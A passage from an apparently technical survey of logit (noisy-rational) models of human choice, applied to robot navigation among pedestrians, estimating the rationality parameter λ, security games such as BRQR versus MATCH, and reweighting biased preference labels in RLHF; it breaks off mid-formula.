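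We can check this in the version of the corridor where the person can also turn back. The logit forecast at λ = 2 is 59% left, 40% right and 1% back, which gives an average utility of 0.90. Two different groups of walkers have that average. In one, about half go left and half go right. In the other, 95% go left and 5% turn back. The table shows the log loss for each group of the logit forecast and of the fixed-error-rate forecast (59% left, 20% right, 20% back).

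| Forecast | Half left, half right | 95% left, 5% back |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, λ = 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fixed error rate | 1.06 | 0.58 |

The logit forecast does equally well in both cases. The other forecast does better with one group and worse with the other.

Suppose the robot gains 1 by going right when a person turns back, because the corridor is then free. Going right gains the robot 1 every time with the second group but loses it about 4.6 per encounter with the first. The robot should therefore go right with the second group and wait with the first, even though the log loss is the same for both.

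Grünwald and Dawid show that scoring a forecast by something other than log loss requires a different kind of entropy. Farnia and Tse (2016) score forecasts by the number of wrong guesses and derive a different classifier, related to the support vector machine. So the guarantee for the logit rule is specific to log loss. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximize entropy, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own.

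People usually make a series of choices and see some of the results before making the next one. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the guarantee to this case. Their *causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty in each choice given what the person knew at the time, but leaves out the uncertainty in how the world responds. If the forecaster instead maximized the entropy of whole paths, a route through a jostling crowd would become more likely just because it can end in many ways. Gleave and Toyer note that this would bias the model towards risky actions. The causal version still applies the logit rule at each step, but an action's value includes what the person can expect from later choices.

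Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect flights by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering, then tried to recover the cost function behind them. A rival method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrated flights optimal, and none existed. The controller based on the noisy model did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. However, the flaws in these flights were random, so the test favoured a model that treats flaws as noise.

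A later paper, *Computational Rationalization* (2011), extends the minimax argument to several interacting players. It assumes approximate rationality by requiring the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour.

All these guarantees require the forecaster to have the right averages. The causal version also assumes the forecaster knows how the world responds to each action. A robot that has watched five passes may have neither. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that averages from small samples are only approximate and suggest allowing for the error when fitting the model.

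The corridor robot example shows how much a wrong average can matter. At λ = 20, the robot's expected average log loss is 0.09, but the actual loss is 3.95 if the person follows the logit rule with the true utilities. At λ = 2, the expected loss is 0.67 and the actual loss is 0.75. The guarantee fails in both cases, but the actual loss exceeds the expected loss by far less with the noisier model.

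### Ties

Best-response planning has another weakness even when the agent knows the utilities exactly. In a *security game*, a defender commits to guarding targets with certain probabilities. An attacker sees those probabilities and picks one target. Suppose the attacker prefers target A. The defender adds protection to A only until target B is equally attractive, because adding more would send the attacker to B. The defender's best plan therefore often leaves several targets exactly tied.

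The standard solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour. The usual justification is that the defender can make the favourable target strictly better for the attacker by changing the plan very slightly. That works against an attacker who best-responds. Against a logit attacker with λ = 2, a payoff gap of 0.01 makes one target only 2% more likely to be chosen than another. Making it ten times as likely takes a gap of 1.15, and the defender may have to give up a lot elsewhere to create one.

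Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, turn this into a theorem. Let D(t) be the defender's expected payoff if the attacker picks target t. The standard solution counts on the largest D(t) among the tied targets. Under the logit rule, tied targets have equal utilities and therefore equal probabilities. As λ grows, the probability of every other target vanishes, and the defender's payoff approaches the average of D(t) over the tied targets. The standard solution thus overstates the value of its own plan by

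largest D(t) − average D(t)

This gap remains however small the attacker's noise becomes. A defender who plans for a slightly noisy attacker can usually get close to the promised value by choosing a different plan, in which the tied targets are about equally good for the defender.

Rahman and colleagues apply this to computer networks, where the defender places decoys among real machines. In their main example, with 16 machines, the standard plan leaves five tied: three copies of a server and two gateways. The plan's calculated payoff for the defender is −76.92, but an attack on a gateway gives −78.2. If an attack on any of the servers gives the calculated −76.92, the average over the five is −77.43. Against simulated noisy attackers, the defender's payoff was between −77.41 and −77.45. Under an older system for scoring the same vulnerabilities, nine targets tie, and the defender's payoffs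 for them range from −63.1 to −91.7. The standard plan then falls about 17 points short of its calculated payoff.

The equal split depends on the attacker treating each copy as a separate option, which is the problem Luce's axiom has with near-duplicates. An attacker who first chose between "a server" and "a gateway" would hit a gateway half the time. The average would then be −77.56, and the standard plan's predicted value would be too high by an even larger margin. As a next step, Rahman and colleagues propose a model that groups similar targets.

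Rahman and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender assumes the wrong λ. They used two sizes of network and two scoring systems, with six assumed and six true values of λ from 0.5 to 50. The plan for a noisy attacker beat the standard plan in all 144 combinations. In the main game, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points, with a mean of 0.19, on losses of about 77. It covered the same five machines as the standard plan with nearly the same probabilities, although the researchers had expected it to spread its decoys more widely. Its advantage came from small adjustments to how it treated the tie.

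Rahman and colleagues also varied the rewards and costs to create 25 further configurations, and report gains of 46% to 175% over the standard plan's average payoff against four simulated attackers. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the main game, where the plan for a noisy attacker averaged −77.25 and the standard plan −77.44, a difference of only 0.2%. The discrepancy may arise because they rescale the payoffs separately for each configuration, and a percentage of a utility depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 77.2 to every payoff in the main game would not change anyone's choices, but the same gain of 0.19 points would become 79%. The plan for a noisy attacker won in all 25 configurations, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to how much a defender would gain.

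An attacker who does not follow the logit rule at all is a harder test. Rahman and colleagues ran their plan for λ = 2, unchanged, against 18 simulated attackers, including some logit ones. It did better than the standard plan against 12, about the same against two and slightly worse against four.

It won against attackers whose errors followed a bell curve, as expected, because any independent noise that treats all targets alike splits an exact tie evenly. Its largest win, of 1.08 points, was against an attacker who accepted any target close to the best and then picked the one that hurt the defender most. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points to attackers who best-respond apart from a fixed error rate, and to a level-1 attacker, who best-responds to a defender placing decoys at random. These attackers concentrate on a single target, and the level-1 attacker picks the one that the standard solution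 assumes.

A noisy attacker can do more harm than a precise one. In one of the smaller networks, the defender's best achievable payoff was −47.34 against an almost random attacker (λ = 0.1) and close to −48.94 against an almost perfect one, but −51.19 at λ = 0.5. This can happen because the two sides value the machines differently. In a zero-sum game, the defender could safely assume perfect play even if the attacker made errors.

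These attackers were all simulated, and each made one choice with no chance to learn. All the networks were built from the same eight known vulnerabilities. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on favourable ties, but the experiments do not show how large the benefit would be against human attackers.

### Errors of the wrong size or shape

Logit noise protects an agent against errors of roughly the size and shape that it assumes, but it gives no worst-case guarantee. The entropy formula limits the size. The logit choice must score at least as well as always taking the best action, which earns no entropy bonus. With n actions the bonus is at most ln(n)/λ, so the model never predicts an average shortfall in utility greater than this. For three actions and λ = 2, the limit is 0.55. A distracted walker who picks at random among left, right and turning back exceeds that limit, falling short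 by 0.73 on average.

Smith proves a similar limit on single large mistakes. In the corridor, it means that an action that loses the person more than about 2.05 in utility has a probability below 5%. If people make such mistakes more often, an agent that relies on this model will be unprepared for them.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose the robot has only seen the person without a box, so it has not learned that they keep right when carrying one. It has learned a utility gap of 2 in favour of left. At λ = 2 it predicts with 98% probability that the person will go left, so it goes right and collides every time they carry a box. With λ below 1.15 it would wait instead, but it would also wait for everyone else whose learned gap is less than 2.

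The logit rule also does not account for harm to the robot. It moves probability towards actions that the person likes almost as much as the best one, even if they would be disastrous for the robot. Hashidate uses one parameter for the noise in a player's own choice and another, θ, for how far the player distrusts a belief about the other player. A distrustful player multiplies the probability of each possibility by exp(−v/θ), where v measures how favourable it is, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

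If the corridor robot did this with its own gains, at λ = 20 and θ = 3, its estimated probability of a collision would rise from 2% to 42%, and it would wait. An agent that uses worst-case planning goes further and prepares for whichever response, within stated limits, would hurt it most.

This kind of pessimism can do harm where cooperation is possible. In one of Hashidate's examples, a player believes there is a 64% chance that the other is altruistic enough to support cooperation, but acts as if the chance were 36% when θ = 5 and about 1% when θ = 1. Cooperation then breaks down, even if the original belief was correct.

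## How much noise to assume

A noisy model protects the corridor robot only if λ is below about 11.5. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often left λ out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for everything. An agent can estimate λ from data instead, but how it should use the data depends on what λ is supposed to measure.

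### A trait of the person, or confidence in the model

λ usually represents how careful a person is, with higher values for more careful people. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat λ as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. The formula stays the same, but a low λ now means that the model explains the person's movements badly, however sensible those movements are.

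Suppose someone walking towards a door swerves around spilled coffee that the robot cannot see. The swerve looks like a mistake, so the robot lowers its estimate of λ. On the trait reading, this means the person is erratic, so the robot should keep its distance from them tomorrow as well and trust their instructions less. On the confidence reading, it means something is missing from the robot's map, so the robot should be less sure of its predictions about anyone who crosses that patch of floor, and should recover its confidence in this walker once they are past the spill. Fisac and colleagues add that the robot can use a fall in λ to decide when to re-estimate the rest of its model.

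### Fitting λ to a record of choices

The standard way to estimate λ is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the person chose actions h₁, h₂ and so on, the quantity to maximize is

log-likelihood = Σ [λ × u(hᵢ) − log Σ exp(λ × u(k))]

The maximum-likelihood value of λ is the one at which the average utility the model predicts equals the average utility of the recorded choices. Only the product of λ and utility can be estimated from choices, so this method needs utilities that are already known. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people what to aim for. They used four stated goals with five responses each, and fitted λ to the results. They admit that this is a research convenience, and that it may be hard to get people outside the laboratory to adopt an assigned goal.

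In the corridor, the fitted λ is the log odds of going left divided by the utility gap of 0.2. The table shows the result for ten recorded passes.

| Passes on the left | Fitted λ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | Wait |
| 6 of 10 | 2.0 | Wait |
| 8 of 10 | 6.9 | Wait |
| 9 of 10 | 11.0 | Wait |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | Go right |

If a person goes left ten times in a row, maximum likelihood estimates zero noise, and the noisy model reduces to best response. Someone who goes left 80% of the time will produce such a record about one time in nine, and a robot that then always goes right will lose 1.2 per encounter on average. The maximum likelihood estimate is a single number that doesn't indicate how little data it is based on.

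### Estimating λ during an interaction

Guo and Gmytrasiewicz keep a whole probability distribution over λ and update it after every action. They start from an exponential distribution, with density proportional to exp(−0.1 × λ) and a mean of 10. Each observed action multiplies the density by the logit probability of that action. After n actions with a total utility of U, the density is proportional to

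exp(λ × (U − 0.1)) / (Σ exp(λ × u(k)))ⁿ

The agent therefore needs to store only the running total U and the count n, not the history. In the example, the other agent chooses among actions worth 0, 2 and 10.

| Observed choices | Average λ | Predicted chance of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 98.8% |
| Best action 3 times | 10.2 | 99.6% |
| Best action 30 times | 10.5 | 99.96% |
| Each action once | 0.11 | 55% |
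| Each action 10 times | 0.03 | 40% |

Thirty perfect choices barely change the estimate of λ, while three mixed ones cut it by a factor of almost 100. The best action is worth 8 more than the next one, so the model predicts it almost every time when λ is above 1, and seeing it again barely helps distinguish one high value from another. A mistake that loses 8 or 10 is nearly impossible at all of those values, which is why the mixed choices lower the estimate so much.

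Guo and Gmytrasiewicz's starting distribution gives the best action a 98.8% chance before anyone has acted, although they call it uninformed. The strength of this assumption depends on the size of the utilities. In the corridor, where the gap is only 0.2, the same distribution starts with P(left) at 79%. The robot then needs six lefts in a row before it goes right, while under maximum likelihood it would need only one.

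The two-number summary works only if the person faces the same known utilities every time. If the utilities switch among a few known sets, the agent can keep a separate count for each set, provided it can tell which one applies. If they vary continuously, as they do for someone walking across a room, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz show that the standard way to derive such a summary fails. They suggest rounding the utilities to a few sets or approximating the update numerically.

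### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

Robots avoid this difficulty by considering only a short list of λ values. The method of Fisac and colleagues, called *confidence-aware prediction*, works as follows:

1. Give each λ on the list a starting probability. About ten values are enough.
2. Observe the person's next movement and use the logit rule to calculate how probable each λ made it.
3. Multiply the probability of each λ by that number, then rescale so that they add up to 1.
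4. Move all the probabilities slightly towards equality, so that old observations gradually lose their influence.
5. Forecast the next movement by averaging the predictions for all the λ values, weighted by their probabilities. Repeat this for later movements to map where the person might be.
6. Reject any route with too high a chance of collision. The limit in their tests was 1%.

For the corridor robot, take a list with only two values, λ = 2 and λ = 20, and equal belief in each. P(left) starts at 0.79, midway between 0.60 and 0.98. Now the person goes right. This had a probability of 0.401 under λ = 2 and 0.018 under λ = 20, so the belief in λ = 2 becomes

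0.401 / (0.401 + 0.018) = 0.96

and P(left) drops to 0.62. The table leaves out step 4 and starts each row again from equal belief.

| Observed | Belief in λ = 2 | P(left) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.79 | Wait |
| One right | 0.96 | 0.62 | Wait |
| One left | 0.38 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Two lefts | 0.27 | 0.88 | Wait |
| Three lefts | 0.18 | 0.91 | Go right |

Three lefts are just enough, with an expected gain of only 0.02. One right lowers confidence so much that it takes seven lefts to cancel it.

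Step 4 makes sense under only one of the two readings of λ, because a fixed trait gives no reason to discount old observations. Suppose the person has gone left 20 times and then, perhaps because they have started carrying a box, goes right every time. Without step 4, the robot is so sure of λ = 20 that it collides three times before it starts to wait. If it instead moves its belief a tenth of the way towards equality after each observation, it collides once.

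Changing λ can flatten a forecast but cannot reverse it. If a robot adjusts only λ and meets someone who always goes right, it will wait at every encounter and never learn that it could pass on the left. It can learn this if it also considers that the utilities in its model may be reversed. If it starts with equal belief in all four combinations of utilities and λ, its P(right) reaches 0.92 after the person goes right four times, and it goes left. Fisac and colleagues describe a joint belief of this kind over λ and the person's possible destinations.

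They tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them around a simulated drone. For comparison, they ran the same planner with λ fixed at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive version kept further from them than either fixed version and arrived sooner. A permanently low λ was therefore not the safest choice. However, the recorded walkers could not react to the drone, so the test leaves out much of how people and robots interact.

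The original method calculated probabilities for every place a person could be, which limited robots to moving slowly around one or two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced this calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each walker gets a λ and a goal drawn from the robot's current belief, then takes random steps according to the logit rule. A graphics processor moves them all at once, and the places where they end up form the forecast.

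A ten-step forecast for one person takes 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over a plain Python version of their own algorithm on an ordinary processor. Compiling that version alone makes it 11 times faster, and the graphics processor accounts for the remaining factor of about 29. That factor still matters in practice, because the compiled version takes 0.23 seconds on the ordinary processor, and in that time a walker and a robot approaching each other at normal speeds get about half a metre closer.

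Lu and colleagues' robot moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, averaging 0.7 metres per second and making 11 forecasts a second. There were some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also saw people change course because of the robot, which the model does not allow for. They did not run a robot with a fixed λ for comparison, so the trial is evidence that the method is fast enough, but not that adapting λ made the robot safer.

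### The freezing robot

At first, the same robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movements for anyone who was standing still. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) had described the extreme form of this problem, called the *freezing robot* problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

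If a robot's route passes ten people, and each independently has a 2% chance of stepping into it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. To keep that chance at 1%, the forecast for each person must be about 0.1%. If each person chooses between stepping in and staying out, the logit rule gives a probability that low only when λ times the utility gap is at least 6.9. With only one person on the route, 4.6 would be enough. A λ that works well in a nearly empty corridor can therefore stop a robot in a crowded cafeteria.

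More confident forecasts would help, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that they cannot solve the problem. Even a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk finds no gap if there are enough people, because each path takes up some of the floor. Uncertainty makes this worse. A sparse crowd can also cause trouble if people walk shoulder to shoulder, because the robot goes all the way around them when they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

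People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's model starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then makes any combination of paths less probable if two of them come close. At each moment, it multiplies the probability by

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two and h is roughly how close pedestrians come when they pass. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the paths meet and 0.87 at a distance of 2h. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

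In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared cooperative and non-cooperative robot planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. The best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. An experimenter had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd, but this was true for every planner.

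A robot can also count on too much cooperation. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, report that an earlier cooperative planner had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recorded pedestrian data. They blame simulated people who yield too easily. (Recorded people cannot yield to a robot at all, so the second test may be too harsh.)

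*Frozone* (2020) tries to reduce freezing without relying on people to make room. Its planner identifies pedestrians who might box the robot in and steers away from the area around them. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds without human cooperation. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can instead address people to clear a path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies overly wide forecasts as one cause of freezing, but agrees that perfect forecasts of individuals would not be enough to prevent it. Raising λ can at best partly reduce freezing, because a model in which people never make room is misspecified at every λ.

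### Different values for different situations

Modeling even one person may require more than one λ. Estimates differ from game to game, and *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) reports large differences within a single game. In that game, 45 people each played 16 versions of a task in which they walked across a grid to a workstation while a simulated robot fetched the right tool. Players visited 399 different positions, and they nearly always took a step on a shortest route in about 60% of them and almost never did in about 10%.

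Much of the second group is probably due to small samples, since most of those positions had a single visitor who took one wrong step. The conversion to λ is also doubtful. Hanina and colleagues calculate λ from the share of best moves, using a formula that gives a positive value to someone who is right half the time. If there are only two moves and one is better, that person is guessing, and λ should be 0 under the logit rule.

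Ghosal and colleagues varied λ by type of feedback. Their robot inferred what a person wanted on a simulated grid from demonstrations, choices between two routes, or the moment the person stopped it. They found that overestimating λ did much more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option with utility 0.5 below the best one, the probability of that choice under the correct utilities is at most exp(−0.5λ), which is 37% at λ = 2 but less than 0.005% at λ = 20. At the higher value, a single such mistake makes the robot nearly rule out the correct utilities. If the person makes no mistakes, the correct utilities remain among the best-fitting ones at any λ.

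They therefore advise erring toward a low λ when a good estimate is unavailable. This is sensible for learning what someone wants, but it has limits. At λ = 0 every possible set of utilities fits equally well, so the robot learns nothing, and a robot that acts on a very low λ may freeze. Underestimating λ also led a robot to choose worse questions in one simulation. People were very reliable when comparing routes (λ = 10) and poor at demonstrating them (λ = 0.1), but the robot assumed λ = 1 for both and so underrated the comparisons.

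Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting λ separately for each type of feedback improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback. In simulations, fitting λ also helped with people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments. It did not help with people who were too optimistic, because the best-fitting λ changed with what the person wanted.

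Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate λ for every answer. Their subject is the preference data that developers use to train language models. A person sees two responses and picks the better one, and a *reward model* learns scores that explain these choices through the two-option logit rule. Developers normally use one λ for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues have another language model estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

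λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The constant k controls how sharply λ falls as D rises, and θ controls where it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a λ of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and has almost no effect on training. The judge rates only the chosen response, so a good answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight.

Their main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first information they see. The researchers simulated preferences without human annotators. For each question, they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one, and they marked the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of cases. They then trained a language model on the resulting scores and counted how often it gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased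 answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, λ fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers, λ adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the other fixed values of λ tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, did about as badly as 1. This is unsurprising because, when λ is the same for every comparison, the reward model can compensate for a lower value by spreading its scores further apart without changing the ranking. Only differences in λ between comparisons can change which answer ranks highest.

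The results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that it recognized more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types where its ratings pointed the wrong way and reversing those ratings. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which human preferences count.

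The method can give a biased choice less weight, but it cannot turn that choice into evidence for the better answer. Even in the hardest of these tests, one label in six was correct. If every annotator had made the same mistake, lowering λ would have left the reward model with almost nothing to learn from.

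## Noise or worst-case planning: a test with human players

If λ is hard to estimate and people's errors may not be random, an agent could plan for the worst case instead of modeling the person. Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly in security games, where hundreds of people played the attacker against both kinds of plan.

### Eight gates and three guards

In a security game, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard is there. At an unguarded target the attacker gets a reward Rₐ and the defender a penalty P_d. At a guarded one the attacker gets a penalty Pₐ and the defender a reward R_d. If the defender guards a target with probability x, an attack on it is worth

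attacker: Uₐ = x × Pₐ + (1 − x) × Rₐ

defender: U_d = x × R_d + (1 − x) × P_d

Guarding a target more heavily always helps the defender and hurts the attacker at that target. But the game is usually not zero-sum, because a target worth little to the attacker may be worth a lot to the defender.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, built a web game in which three guards protect eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. The player sees the payoffs and each gate's chance of having a guard, then opens one gate. The table shows how 90 people played one of these games against a plan from DOBSS, a program used to make the airport's real security schedules. DOBSS assumes that the attacker best-responds and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

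| Gate | Chance of a guard | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.0 | −4.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 78% | 1.0 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 8% | 1.0 | −3.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 47% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 6 | 0% | 1.0 | −6.0 | 7 |
| 7 | 60% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 8 | 0% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 24 |

All eight gates are tied for the attacker. DOBSS predicts an attack on gate 2 and a defender payoff of 5.8, but only 10 of the 90 players attacked that gate, and the defender averaged about −0.2. The theorem of Rahman and colleagues predicts that a slightly noisy attacker will split attacks evenly over the tied gates, which would give the defender −0.3.

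### Three plans for an imperfect attacker

*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) first described the noisy alternative, *BRQR*, short for "best response to quantal response". BRQR assumes that the attacker follows the logit rule with Uₐ as the utility, and chooses the guarding probabilities that maximize Σ qᵢ × U_d(i), where qᵢ is the predicted probability of an attack on target i. This is the quantal Stackelberg solution for a security game. The defender's payoff can have many peaks, so the program searches from 300 random starting points and keeps the best plan it finds, which may not be the best possible.

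*Maximin* is the purest form of worst-case planning. It ignores the attacker's payoffs and maximizes the defender's lowest payoff across the gates. In the game above, it spreads the guards so that an attack on any gate gives the defender a payoff of about −0.2.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents COBRA, a less pessimistic form of worst-case planning. COBRA assumes the attacker may choose any target within a fixed margin ε of the attacker's best option, and it plans for whichever of those targets hurts the defender most. It also allows for *anchoring*, here a tendency to see the guards as more evenly spread than they are. With no margin and no anchoring, COBRA gives the same plan as DOBSS, and with a large enough margin it becomes maximin. In a trial with 218 people and 2,960 games, COBRA did substantially better than DOBSS.

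COBRA offers no protection beyond the margin. In the game above, it calculated that gate 6 fell just outside the margin, so it left the gate unguarded. Thirteen of the 90 players attacked that gate, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

Yang and colleagues compared these plans in seven games with different payoffs. They tested BRQR with λ = 0.76, fitted to data from the COBRA trial, and with λ = 0.55, fitted to the choices of 80 new players. Between 80 and 91 other people then faced each plan, with no feedback until the end. Both versions of BRQR beat maximin in all seven games, beat DOBSS in six and beat COBRA in five. For λ = 0.76, one of the wins over COBRA was significant only at the 10% level. The table gives the defender's payoffs in the game above, calculated from the published guarding probabilities and choices.

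| Plan | Payoff at the worst gate | Average against players |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | −6.0 | −0.2 |
| Maximin | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| COBRA | −6.0 | 0.1 |
| BRQR, λ = 0.76 | −3.9 | 1.3 |

Maximin gives the defender a good worst case but gives up reward in all other cases. BRQR does best on average because it makes gates 2 and 4 the most attractive to the attacker. At those gates, the defender gains a lot from catching an attacker and loses little from missing one.

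The logit model was no better than DOBSS at predicting the most likely target. Both predict the gate with the highest expected value, and about two thirds of the players chose another one. But the logit model's probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies, with an average distance of 0.23 against 0.76 for DOBSS, because its predictions were less certain, as in the corridor.

### Limiting the damage from a mistake

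The most successful rival to BRQR was a program called MATCH. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), designed it to avoid both COBRA's sudden cutoff and the need to estimate λ. MATCH sets no probabilities for the attacker's choices. It maximizes γ, the defender's payoff if the attacker takes the best target b, subject to a limit on every other target j that a guard does not cover with certainty:

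γ − U_d(j) ≤ β × (Uₐ(b) − Uₐ(j))

The left side is the defender's loss if the attacker picks j instead of b. The bracket on the right is the attacker's own loss from that choice. With β = 1, if the attacker loses 2 points by a mistake, the defender loses at most 2. With β = 0.5, the defender loses at most 1.

At β = 0, MATCH allows the defender no loss when the attacker deviates, however much the attacker loses by deviating. The defender therefore gets at least γ whichever target the attacker chooses, which is the same worst-case guarantee as maximin. As β grows, the limit on the defender's loss stops mattering except at ties, and MATCH produces the same plan as DOBSS.

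In the game above, the best plan for β = 1 has a γ of 2.6, and the attacker's best target is gate 2. The plan guards gate 6 with a probability of 24%, whereas DOBSS left it unguarded. An attacker who picks gate 6 instead of gate 2 gets 5.5 points less, and the defender also gets 5.5 less, ending at −2.9.

BRQR instead weighs such a mistake by its probability. At λ = 0.75, a choice that gives the attacker 5.5 points less than the best one is treated as only 1.6% as likely, so the defender's plan can risk a large loss there in return for a small gain elsewhere. This trade is worthwhile if the probability is right. If people make such large mistakes ten times as often as the logit rule predicts, the defender suffers the large loss more often than planned, whereas the limit in MATCH holds however often they make them.

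MATCH is also easier to compute than BRQR. Its constraints are linear, so standard optimization software can solve the problem exactly, and it ran orders of magnitude faster.

### A contest over 104 games

Pita, John and colleagues tested the two planners on 363 people, who played 8,823 games with 104 different payoff structures. The game again had eight gates and three guards. The players were online workers who received $1.50 plus 15 cents for each point they won in a sample of their games. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to pick an obviously best gate in two check games. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they told players the result after every game.

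The first 69 people played four of the payoff structures from the earlier work, including the one in the tables above. The two planners gave similar plans for these structures, and no gate's guarding probability differed between them by more than 12.6 percentage points. MATCH did significantly better in two of the four, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 new payoff structures, from nearly zero-sum games to games where the two sides' payoffs were unrelated. They picked 100 in which the plans ranged from almost identical to very different, which guards against a handful of games happening to favour one side. They set λ to 0.75 and β to 1 throughout. Of the 253 people who played, 25 to 42 faced each structure.

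MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 42 of the 100 structures and significantly worse in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference. At the 5% level, 100 comparisons between equally good plans would produce a few significant results by chance, so BRQR's six wins may mean very little. MATCH's 42 wins are too many to be chance, but they are not all independent, because the same group of people played up to 17 of the structures.

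The researchers then checked whether BRQR's predicted probabilities matched the players' choices. A standard goodness-of-fit test rejected the predictions in 83 of the 100 structures.

| | MATCH won | No significant difference | BRQR won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction rejected | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Prediction not rejected | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Pita, John and colleagues point out that BRQR won only 3 of the 17 structures where its model might have been right, and conclude that even a decent model may not be enough. The table also supports a reading more favourable to BRQR. MATCH won only 2 of those 17 structures, and almost all of its advantage came from the structures where the noise model had mispredicted the players, where MATCH beat BRQR 40 to 3. Seventeen structures with a few dozen players each are too few to settle which reading is better.

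### Refitting the noise

A poor choice of λ could explain those failures, so the researchers fitted a separate λ to the recorded choices in each of 15 of the payoff structures and had 41 new people play against the new plans. MATCH was still significantly better in 8 structures and BRQR in none. The test rejected the model's predictions in all 15.

All 15 structures came from the 42 that MATCH had already won. Some of those wins must have been partly luck, so MATCH would probably have won fewer of the 15 in a repeat even with the old λ. The seven wins that disappeared are therefore weak evidence that refitting helped. Nobody refit λ in the 52 undecided structures, where a better value might have turned a draw into a win for BRQR.

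The fitted values of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although the players came from the same pool and the payoffs were on the same scale. If λ measured how carefully people choose, it should not change more than a hundredfold between one set of eight gates and another. A defender facing a new set of payoffs would not know which value to use.

The lowest estimate also led to a strange plan. At λ = 0, BRQR expects an attack on each gate with a probability of 1/8, so its expected payoff is

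(1/8) × Σ [P_d(i) + xᵢ × (R_d(i) − P_d(i))]

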